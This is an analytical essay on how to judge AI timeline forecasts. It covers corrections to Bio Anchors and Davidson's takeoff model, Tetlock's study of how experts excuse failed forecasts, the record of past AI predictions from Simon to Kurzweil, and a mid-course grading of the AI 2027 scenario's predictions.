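In 2023 Tom Davidson wrote *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* for Open Philanthropy. The report, a successor to Bio Anchors, added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It also changed the endpoint to AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson estimated that such AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of those tasks. The report's median date was 2043.

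Two years later John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against measurements by Epoch AI. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, in Astral Codex Ten, applies the results to Cotra's report as well. According to Alexander, the main result was that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that difference (1.3-fold versus 3-fold) accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

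Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but had no transformative model to practise on. Her adjustment explains only about a third of the error. The rest came from the paper's rate, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task on which the large gains had already been made, while later research found much faster gains on hard tasks.

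With corrected inputs, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. Alexander concludes that the structure of Bio Anchors was sound and that one bad parameter made its forecast wrong.

That conclusion is a little too neat. A single run of Davidson's model had originally given about 2040, and Epoch's growth rates alone brought it forward only to late 2034. Crox got the rest by cutting the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, on the grounds that AI could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024. That 2.5% was largely a judgement. The interactive version of Davidson's model had also started with growth in effective compute of about 2.5-fold a year, not 3.6-fold, and its physical compute was growing too slowly as well as its algorithms. (Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical compute, so he may have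 mixed up two figures.)

Someone correcting the rate of algorithmic progress in Bio Anchors would also have had to raise Cotra's limit on the total gain. With the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms could improve by at most a factor of 1,000. At threefold a year, they would have reached that limit in a little over six years, by about the end of 2026.

### One bad number, or a respectable answer?

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer in advance. If so, a better estimate of algorithmic progress would just have led Cotra to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter was accusing her only of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit.

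Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom in setting that parameter, because the paper she relied on was practically the only relevant study. Rounding its figure up instead of down would still have given a date that was much too late. The commenter answered that she had freedom elsewhere. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She listed about five changes behind the update, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She also attributed the update mostly to thinking and talking with people, and less to events. The commenter found it suspicious that her view moved in the same direction as opinion around her, but conceded that she updated before the release of ChatGPT, which was when opinion shifted most.

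According to a summary of Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she made that update partly because she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative AI. The summary gives her new probabilities as 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Anyone who compares the 2020 and 2022 dates as if they were for the same thing will overstate how much she changed her mind.

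The same spreadsheet can also produce a much earlier date. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls replacing each value at the time with one he found more plausible and getting a median of around 2030. He thinks working with the model changed his intuitions rather than the other way round, though he admits it is hard to be sure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of Open Philanthropy's forecasts, asked why anyone should use a method that can give 2030 as easily as 2050 instead of admitting that the intuition came first.

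We can partly test the charge of social pressure by looking at the direction of the errors. If Cotra had been steering towards a respectable date, her errors should all lean the same way, while honest errors should partly cancel out. Alexander says the smaller errors did all lean the same way as the big one. This is weak evidence for the commenter, because three independent errors will all lean the same way a quarter of the time, and errors about one industry's growth aren't independent.

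Alexander has the better argument about the model's structure. The model's claim that progress would come from growing effective compute has held up, and Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close. But this doesn't make the original date good evidence. If reasonable people could enter their own values and get any date from 2030 to 2050, the spreadsheet mainly helped them see where they disagreed. The corrected model's agreement with current expectations is also weak evidence, because Crox chose the 2.5% in early 2025, after expectations had changed.

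The original distribution was also too narrow, giving less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. Using a range for each would have shown that the growth rate was the input that mattered, and would have given early dates more probability. So even if the mechanism was right and the growth rate was an honest mistake, Cotra could have done better by treating the growth rate as uncertain.

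The mistake also had practical consequences. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) gave his view that Open Philanthropy had reached bad timelines by invalid reasoning and then let them control its funding, and he invited readers to prove him wrong. A model with a sound structure but the wrong growth rate was still a bad guide for a funder deciding in 2021 whether to prepare for AI in the 2030s.

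### "Right, but the timing was off"

Many forecasters who miss a date say they were right about what would happen and wrong only about when, without naming a faulty parameter. The psychologist Philip Tetlock often heard this from political experts. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) describes how he collected forecasts from 284 experts and followed them for almost 20 years. The experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election.

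Some of the experts also told Tetlock how confident they were in their own theory, and how likely each outcome was if that theory was right and if its main rival was right. Bayes' rule then gives how much each outcome should change their confidence. Tetlock asked for their confidence again once the outcome was known. He had also sorted the experts into *hedgehogs*, who explain most things with one big idea, and *foxes*, who draw on many smaller ones. Among those whose forecasts had failed, foxes lowered their confidence by about 59% of the amount their earlier answers required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. If confidence should have fallen from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have gone down to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

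Tetlock sorted the experts' explanations into seven defences. Each has an obvious version for AI:

- The conditions for the forecast never held. ("I assumed there would be no export controls.")
- An outside shock intervened. ("The war cut off the supply of chips.")
- It almost happened. ("They were one training run away.")
- The timing was off. ("It's still coming, a few years late.")
- The subject is too unpredictable for the miss to mean anything. ("Nobody can forecast technology.")
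- It was the right mistake to make. ("Better to warn people too early than too late.")
- An unlikely outcome happened to occur. ("I only said 70%.")

Any of these defenses of a missed forecast can be true. Experts who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union argued that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded, and they may have been right. "I only said 70%" is a good answer from someone who did say 70%, as long as they don't need it too often. A government pause would violate the conditions that most AI timelines assume.

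The experts showed bias in when they used these defences. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, by Tetlock, compared experts whose conditional forecasts had failed with experts whose forecasts had come true. Those who had been wrong used the defences far more, which helped them stay confident in the beliefs behind their forecasts. Those who had been right seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong, although the close-call argument applies equally to correct forecasts. Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007) summarises a talk in which Tetlock described the same habit among advisers on the left and the right, who had both misjudged the Soviet Union in the Gorbachev years and explained away their mistakes. He saw this as a case of what people used to call an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people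 learn nothing whatever the outcome.

The timing defence is particularly weak for AI timelines, because people were usually arguing about the timing. Many people who rejected a forecast of AGI by 2025 would have agreed that AGI was possible at some point, so a forecaster who drops the date and keeps "it's coming" keeps only the claim those critics could accept. Sceptics can use the same defence, since someone who predicted in 2022 that progress was about to stall can say every year that the stall is still coming.

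A forecaster can reasonably claim that only the date was wrong if their explanation for the delay also accounts for its length. Suppose they expected effective compute to grow 10.7-fold a year, but it grew 3.6-fold. In a simplified calculation, progress expected to take 12 years would then take 22. The forecaster can publish the new date, and others can check both the growth rate and the arithmetic.

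### Repairs that take a risk

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were right not to abandon a theory at the first failed prediction. In his account, a *research programme* has a *hard core* of ideas that its supporters protect and a *protective belt* of assumptions that they may change when a prediction fails. A change is *progressive* if it leads to new, checkable predictions and some of them come true. A programme is *degenerating* if its supporters only make changes that explain failures after the fact.

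By this standard, Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan were equally good, since each gave astronomers a place to look. Astronomers found Neptune but not Vulcan. Saying after decades of failed searches that Vulcan was there but invisible would have been degenerating.

Crox's repair of Davidson's model also made predictions that could prove wrong. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability should fall by two-thirds each year, including on tasks that Epoch AI hadn't measured. In his central scenario, published in February 2025, AI would be able to automate over 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, over 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and essentially all of them by the end of 2028. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 fits that path surprisingly well. However,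 Crox was counting tasks that AI could take over profitably, weighted by their economic value, while Anthropic was estimating how much of its own work AI was leading under human supervision. The 2027 forecast will be a harder test, because the share would have to more than double in a year.

A forecaster can also revise a forecast by changing its endpoint. Adopting a less demanding definition of transformative AI gives the forecaster an earlier date without any new prediction about the world. This can be reasonable, for example if the original definition left out something important. But the earlier date is not a discovery about AI progress, and reaching the easier milestone does not count as a success for the original forecast.

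### Testing an excuse

When a forecaster says that only the date was wrong, we can start by checking the model's intermediate predictions. If its mechanism is basically right, it should have correctly predicted some earlier steps that a rival would have got wrong. Bio Anchors does fairly well on this test because of its spending forecasts. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is harder to assess. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had included intermediate ones. Without them, if early 2027 passes and Anthropic says it was just a little off, outsiders will have very little from Anthropic to check that claim against.

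We should also check whether anyone flagged the faulty input before the miss. Cotra had written, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and had said that readers might well want to change her assumptions. Critics pointed out the same weakness years before the outcome was known. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, for example, remarked that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. These early warnings make it much more believable that algorithmic progress really caused the miss and wasn't just a convenient explanation. Flagging the weakness doesn't entirely excuse it, though, because a forecaster should widen the distribution when an input is both uncertain and decisive, and Cotra didn't widen hers enough.

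A third test is whether the repaired model could also fail. Crox's could, because its slow scenario reaches full automation in about 2036. If effective compute keeps growing at the measured rate well past that year and AI still can't do most cognitive work, the model's defenders can no longer blame a slow parameter, and we should conclude that effective compute isn't enough. The claim that a forecast is "a few years late" can't fail in this way until someone specifies how many years that means.

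A final test is whether the forecaster would accept the same excuse from a rival. Suppose that in 2020 one person predicted AGI by 2025 and another predicted that language models would never write useful software. Both were wrong. If the first says that AGI is just late, they should be willing to hear the second say that the collapse of AI coding is just late. If they find the second excuse absurd, they need to point to a difference in the evidence, such as steadily improving performance at longer tasks, and not just to the conclusion they prefer. It's best to settle which excuses are valid before knowing who will need them. Two forecasters who disagree about 2030 could agree now that a war or a government pause would void both forecasts, but a shortage of investors' money would not.

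### Right for the wrong reason

The same tests apply to forecasts that come true. Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's Bio Anchors when it came out. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* retells his argument, including his prediction that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate showing that AGI is 30 years away. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and the earlier date now looks much better than hers. But he also expected a new paradigm to make her calculations irrelevant. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that this hadn't happened, and that progress had come mainly from the growth in effective compute that Cotra was measuring.

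Alexander still gives Yudkowsky a good deal of credit for arguing that AI could arrive before the 2050s by either of two routes. Existing methods would succeed quickly, or researchers would find them slow and invent something better. Adding a second route can only raise the chance of an early arrival, so the argument was sound even though the route he stressed wasn't the one that mattered. Yet someone who had followed Yudkowsky in 2021 would have had the better date but less reason to expect the huge investment in data centres. Cotra's forecast would have led them to expect that investment, but also to think there was no hurry.

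Nostalgebraist, too, was right partly for the wrong reason. Nostalgebraist's main complaint was that Bio Anchors was little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, would continue. Alexander thinks this turned out not to matter much. The weak point was algorithmic progress, which Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost as an aside.

Errors can also cancel out inside a model. Alexander thinks Cotra's low and high horizon guesses were both far off, the low one because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and the high one because few human projects need years of unbroken planning. The average was still close to a plausible value. Alexander says it is still hard to tell whether that shows the benefit of averaging many guesses or was luck.

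A scoring rule can't show whether a forecaster's model was wrong, because it uses only the probabilities and the outcome. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028 because AI has taken over most AI research, and two forecasters had each put 40% on that year. One expected AI to take over the research. The other expected humans to keep doing it and thought bigger data centres would be enough. They get identical scores, but the second forecaster's model doesn't cover what happens once AI does the research, which people will want to know in 2029.

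## Do decades of failed AI predictions count against new ones?

Many people discount new AI forecasts without testing the forecaster's model, because they think the past failures are reason enough. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have repeatedly predicted human-level machines within a generation, and every prediction whose deadline has passed was wrong. Some came from founders of the field, who knew the technology as well as anyone and believed they had good evidence. Outsiders can rarely judge whether today's evidence is better, but they can see the same kind of people making the same kind of claim, so they might reasonably conclude that new predictions deserve very little weight.

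Counting past failures against a new forecast means placing it in a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and using their outcomes to predict its own. How well this works depends on how closely the past cases resemble the new one, so it matters what the earlier forecasters predicted and how they went wrong.

### Simon and Minsky

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist (2020) reprints its four predictions for the next ten years:

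- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

The chess prediction came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The mathematics prediction took about as long if we count the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program proved in 1996. AI has met any reasonable reading of that prediction since 2026, when it solved a wave of math problems. The music prediction has no clear date, because Simon didn't say which critics had to approve. The psychology prediction still hasn't come true.

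In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This is the timing defence again, though chess took four times as long as he had predicted.

Simon's other famous prediction was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. He thinks people exaggerate it, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines can do it. The context therefore softens Simon's prediction about employment, which has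 held up quite well, but not his prediction about ability, which was false in 1980 and 1985 and is still false for much physical work.

The most quoted prediction may never have been made. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers Darrach visited, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The article also says that other researchers thought it would take 15 years, but that claim is no more reliable.

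Minsky was too optimistic even if we set aside the disputed quotation. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, that prediction had failed by 1997.

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science and technology in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

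### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, according to The New Republic. Quotations often omit what he said next, "It might be 10 years", which doubles the time allowed.

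Gans, an economist who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice was bad. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), which isn't what happens to a dying profession. (Some of the evidence people cite against Hinton is beside the point. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists take the scans, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret them.)

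Hinton's prediction itself did much better. Smithsonian Magazine reported in 2026 that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. If that means reading images, his five-year estimate was wrong and his ten-year estimate was roughly right. According to The Decoder, Hinton thinks he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, but had the direction right. The narrow focus seems the more serious mistake, because it led him from a correct forecast of a technical trend to the assumption that the profession would change with it.

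### Grading Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made so many dated predictions that people can grade them as a group. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009, most of them published in 1999. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct, he claimed a success rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They rated about 42% as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, volunteers rated only about a quarter as true or weakly true, and more than half as plainly false.

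Much of the gap comes from how generously the grader reads a prediction. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 there would be a supercomputer about ten times faster than any that existed that year. When critics pointed this out, he replied that Google's whole network counted as one. Even the volunteers' figures don't measure his foresight, because nobody worked out how many of the predictions a well-informed person would have got right by assuming existing trends would continue.

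His best-known prediction hasn't come due. It is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. They used 257 predictions that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

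The joke fits 34 of the 95 predictions (36%), which put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern among experts (21 of 62) and non-experts (13 of 33), and a similar one among the 15 predictions that had already failed. They concluded that experts were no better than anyone else and that newer predictions probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

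The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the dataset had no column for whether someone was an expert. The authors had used a column recording whether a prediction *relied on expert authority*, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil and Good therefore appeared in both groups, along with at least three others. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error. Grace's group had sorted the forecasters by what they did, and Armstrong used those groups to redo the comparison:

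| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though both groups are small. People who think AGI is close are more likely to go and work on it, which may explain the gap. That doesn't mean the AGI researchers were wrong, and most forecasters in 2026 give dates much closer to 2033 than to 2051.

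For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts cleaned up the data by removing duplicates, survey results and predictions that weren't about general AI, and by adding some missing predictions, which left 65. In all six predictions made before 1980, the wait for AI was shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years. If those six had been typical, the chance of all of them falling below the median would have been only 1.6% (0.5⁶). So the early forecasters whom people quote most seem to have been unusually optimistic. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waits, though most were made within 20 years of one another.

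Even if every forecaster had said that AGI was 20 years away, this wouldn't show that the latest ones were wrong. Someone who said it in 1960 was wrong, but someone who said it in 2010 will be right if AGI arrives in 2030.

### What lists of failures leave out

Keenable lists 29 people whose AI predictions missed their deadlines. Because the list includes only failed predictions, its failure rate would be 100% however many correct predictions those people had also made. It includes Minsky's disputed quotation and a date from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Keenable describes as a modal estimate and not a promise. As we saw with *AI 2027*, a forecaster can consider one year the most likely and still expect it to pass without the event.

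Such lists also contain few predictions that AI would *not* do something. Of Keenable's 12 entries since 2016, only one was too pessimistic. In it, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that by 2020 the press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era. Sceptics seldom attach a deadline to their claims, and we may have to wait 50 years to include a prediction of "not for 50 years", unless AI succeeds sooner. The record should include the many recent forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress as well as Simon's.

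The record also has gaps where we would expect failures. Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, rather than human-level machines. So not every generation of researchers promised human-level AI.

Surveying a whole group gives a better picture. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first group's forecast had failed by 1992 and the second's, on most definitions, by 2022. The largest group's forecast has not failed yet, but it is rarely quoted. AI Impacts found that people who make public statements tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer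 surveys.

Counting failures also makes little sense for an event that can happen only once, because every predicted date that passes before it happens is too early. Simon and Minsky were wrong whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2130, so their failures alone can't help us choose between those dates.

### How much an announcement is worth

Past failures can still affect how much we should trust a new prediction. Suppose an expert says that AGI will arrive within 20 years. The Bayes factor for this statement is the probability that the expert would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false.

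In the 1972 survey, 27% of the experts expected human-level AI within 20 years, and it didn't come. That gives us an observed figure for the chance that an expert predicts AGI when it isn't coming. Suppose 80% would have predicted it if it had been coming, and that before hearing any prediction we would give AGI within 20 years a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25. If a randomly chosen expert then predicts it, the odds rise to 0.25 × 0.80/0.27 = 0.74, a probability of 43%.

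But we don't usually hear from experts picked at random. If journalists seek out the most exciting view, we might have an 80% chance of hearing such an announcement whether or not it is true. The odds then stay at 0.25, because the announcement provides no evidence either way.

A record of failed predictions isn't evidence against AGI. A smoke alarm that goes off every morning is no use for detecting fires, but its false alarms don't make a fire less likely. People make this mistake when they conclude that AGI must be a long way off because past predictions were always wrong. The long wait for AGI is some evidence that it is hard to build, but it would be equally good evidence if nobody had ever made a prediction.

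We might also count past failures against new forecasts twice. Muehlhauser reports that most AI researchers had become wary of optimistic forecasts by the mid-1970s. In 1984, at the height of the expert-systems boom, senior researchers held a panel to warn colleagues about inflated expectations, and introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. If forecasters have already chosen later dates because Simon's and Minsky's predictions failed, making those dates later still for the same reason would overcorrect.

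### Whether the evidence is different now

A natural reply to the historical argument is that forecasters now have much better evidence. Simon admitted in 1957 that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". His examples included one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that proved theorems and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He cited the speed of research but had no measure of it. Forecasters in 2026 can use years of data on effective compute, time horizons and benchmark scores.

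Yet Simon also thought his evidence was different, because he believed he had the elements of a theory of how people solve problems, which no one before him had. Earlier forecasters used measured trends too. The three predictions from 1971 to 1992 all extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Armstrong and Sotala point out that this method works only if reaching human-level AI takes more of the same work and no new ideas, and that forecasters often don't show that this is true.

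Many early researchers made a similar leap with chess, thinking that a program that mastered it would have captured the core of human intelligence. Chess programs became the best players in the world but could do nothing else. Hinton made this kind of leap when he assumed that a program that could read scans could replace radiologists. Forecasting a date for AGI from benchmark scores also requires such a leap, and more data on the scores won't make it more reliable.

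But people at the time could see that the early evidence was thin. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers were bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He suggested that they might need a new design in which no single component had an easily described function, which fits modern neural networks fairly well. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI methods that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have sided with such sceptics if he had studied the question for more than 40 hours at the time, though he admits that hindsight makes it hard to be sure.

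That is a good reason to examine today's evidence instead of relying on the reference class. Some of Shannon's objections no longer apply, since machines now recognise patterns and translate languages well, and they are not confined to one game, as the chess programs were. Simon's list of what people would still do better, which included work on rough terrain and face-to-face service, has stayed accurate for longer. It is a better guide to what could delay transformative AI than the number of past predictions that got the date wrong.

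The record of past forecasts is also too poor to support precise conclusions. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because so many were too vague to judge.

Two parts of the historical argument hold up. An expert's confidence is weak evidence without the reasoning behind it, and a forecast based on a trend needs a separate argument for why the trend leads to AGI. In 1999, someone could have used the historical argument to dismiss Kurzweil, who was already predicting human-level AI for 2029. They would have been right to ignore how sure he sounded. But if they had concluded that 2029 was far too early, they would now have to explain why Kokotajlo, with much better data, put his median at 2030.

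## How has the AI 2027 scenario held up so far?

Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* have already come due. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make the scenario as concrete and quantitative as they could, so that people could work out years later who had been right. Its most dramatic events happen in 2027, but it also gives numbers for 2025 and 2026. We can use these to check whether the world is following the scenario's path, and how fast.

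### What the scenario predicted

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional AI company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them. Specialised agents for coding and research do better. Late in the year, OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world, and its new model, Agent-1, is especially good at speeding up AI research. By early 2027, AI can do all of OpenBrain's coding, and the company reaches superintelligence within the year.

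Here are the main numbers, some of them from the calculations published with the story:

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 72% | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion | 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Agent-1 trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times GPT-4's total | Late 2025 | Probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |
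| AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Leading company worth $2.5 trillion, with revenue of $55 billion | 2026 | Not yet due |
| 80% time horizon of about three working weeks | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

Much of the rest of the scenario is qualitative, and some of its predictions were easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that its account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

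### A critique of the model behind the date

AI 2027 supported its date with a computer model of when AI would become a *superhuman coder*, able to do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extended METR's measurements of time horizon. It started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave similar weight to two curves, one where every doubling takes equally long and one where each takes 10% less time than the one before. They then sped up both curves to allow for AI's help with AI research.

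In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. One target was the steepening curve, whose doubling times form a geometric series:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The forecast's most likely date for a superhuman coder depended very little on what AI could do in 2025. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, that date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

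titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at only 3% to 30%. And titotal fitted two curves to METR's data almost equally well, one of which gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, conceded several points in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It attributed the model's poor results when run backward largely to a bug in the code, which had made the median nine months too early. It paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting all the errors they had found, along with a few small ones the group noticed itself, moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of one by the end of 2027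 from about 55% to about 30%.

They stood by the steepening curve, though, and said it had deserved more weight. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length therefore has an infinite time horizon, and the curve can only reach infinity if it eventually becomes steeper than an exponential. This argument seems right, but it doesn't show that the steepening had begun by 2025 or that 10% per doubling was the right amount, and the date depends on both.

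titotal's broader complaint was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little conceptual or empirical support. The authors answered that people can't avoid the question. Someone who starts a long law degree without thinking about AGI has in effect assumed it is far off. That is a good argument for forecasting, but a weaker one for trusting this particular model, and Lifland himself hadn't trusted it very much. His version gave December 2028, and he had pushed his own median back to 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found yet.

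After this exchange, readers had good reason to discount the model as evidence for 2027, but not to rule 2027 out, since even the corrected version gave that year a probability of about 30%.

### Turning misses into a pace

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. Instead of counting hits, they estimated a *pace of progress*, where 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 50% means it is moving half as fast. For a milestone that has arrived, the calculation is:

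Pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it actually took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that a company would reach $500 billion in about two months. OpenAI took about six, so growth to that valuation was roughly a third as fast as predicted.

An overall pace can be turned into new dates for the events still to come:

New date = 2025.25 + (scenario's date − 2025.25) ÷ pace

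In the formula, 2025.25 is the start of April 2025. AI Futures Project applies it to a milestone called *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder, and the group places it at the start of 2027 in the scenario, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, reaching it would take 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2.33 years, until around August 2027.

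| Pace | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |

The formula stretches the whole scenario evenly, but the authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Allowing for this, they estimate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about half a year to a year later than in the table.

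### The February 2026 grading

The overall pace was about 65%, or 58% to 66% depending on how the categories are averaged. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but this puts heavy weight on computing power, which accounts for seven of the predictions and was mostly on pace. If those seven had all been at 100%, the other eight would need to average only 53% to produce a mean of 75%. The median is even easier to distort. If the seven had all ranked above the rest, the median would have been the best result among the other eight.

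Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure, with good reason. Computing power is an input, and they were never very unsure about how much of it companies would buy. Most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount.

The results on AI capabilities were mixed. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises 13 points to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score had risen only 2.5 points by then, and was 81% at the end of the year. Forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI reported on also overestimated the year-end score, predicting 88%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario and has stayed ahead since, while valuation lagged.

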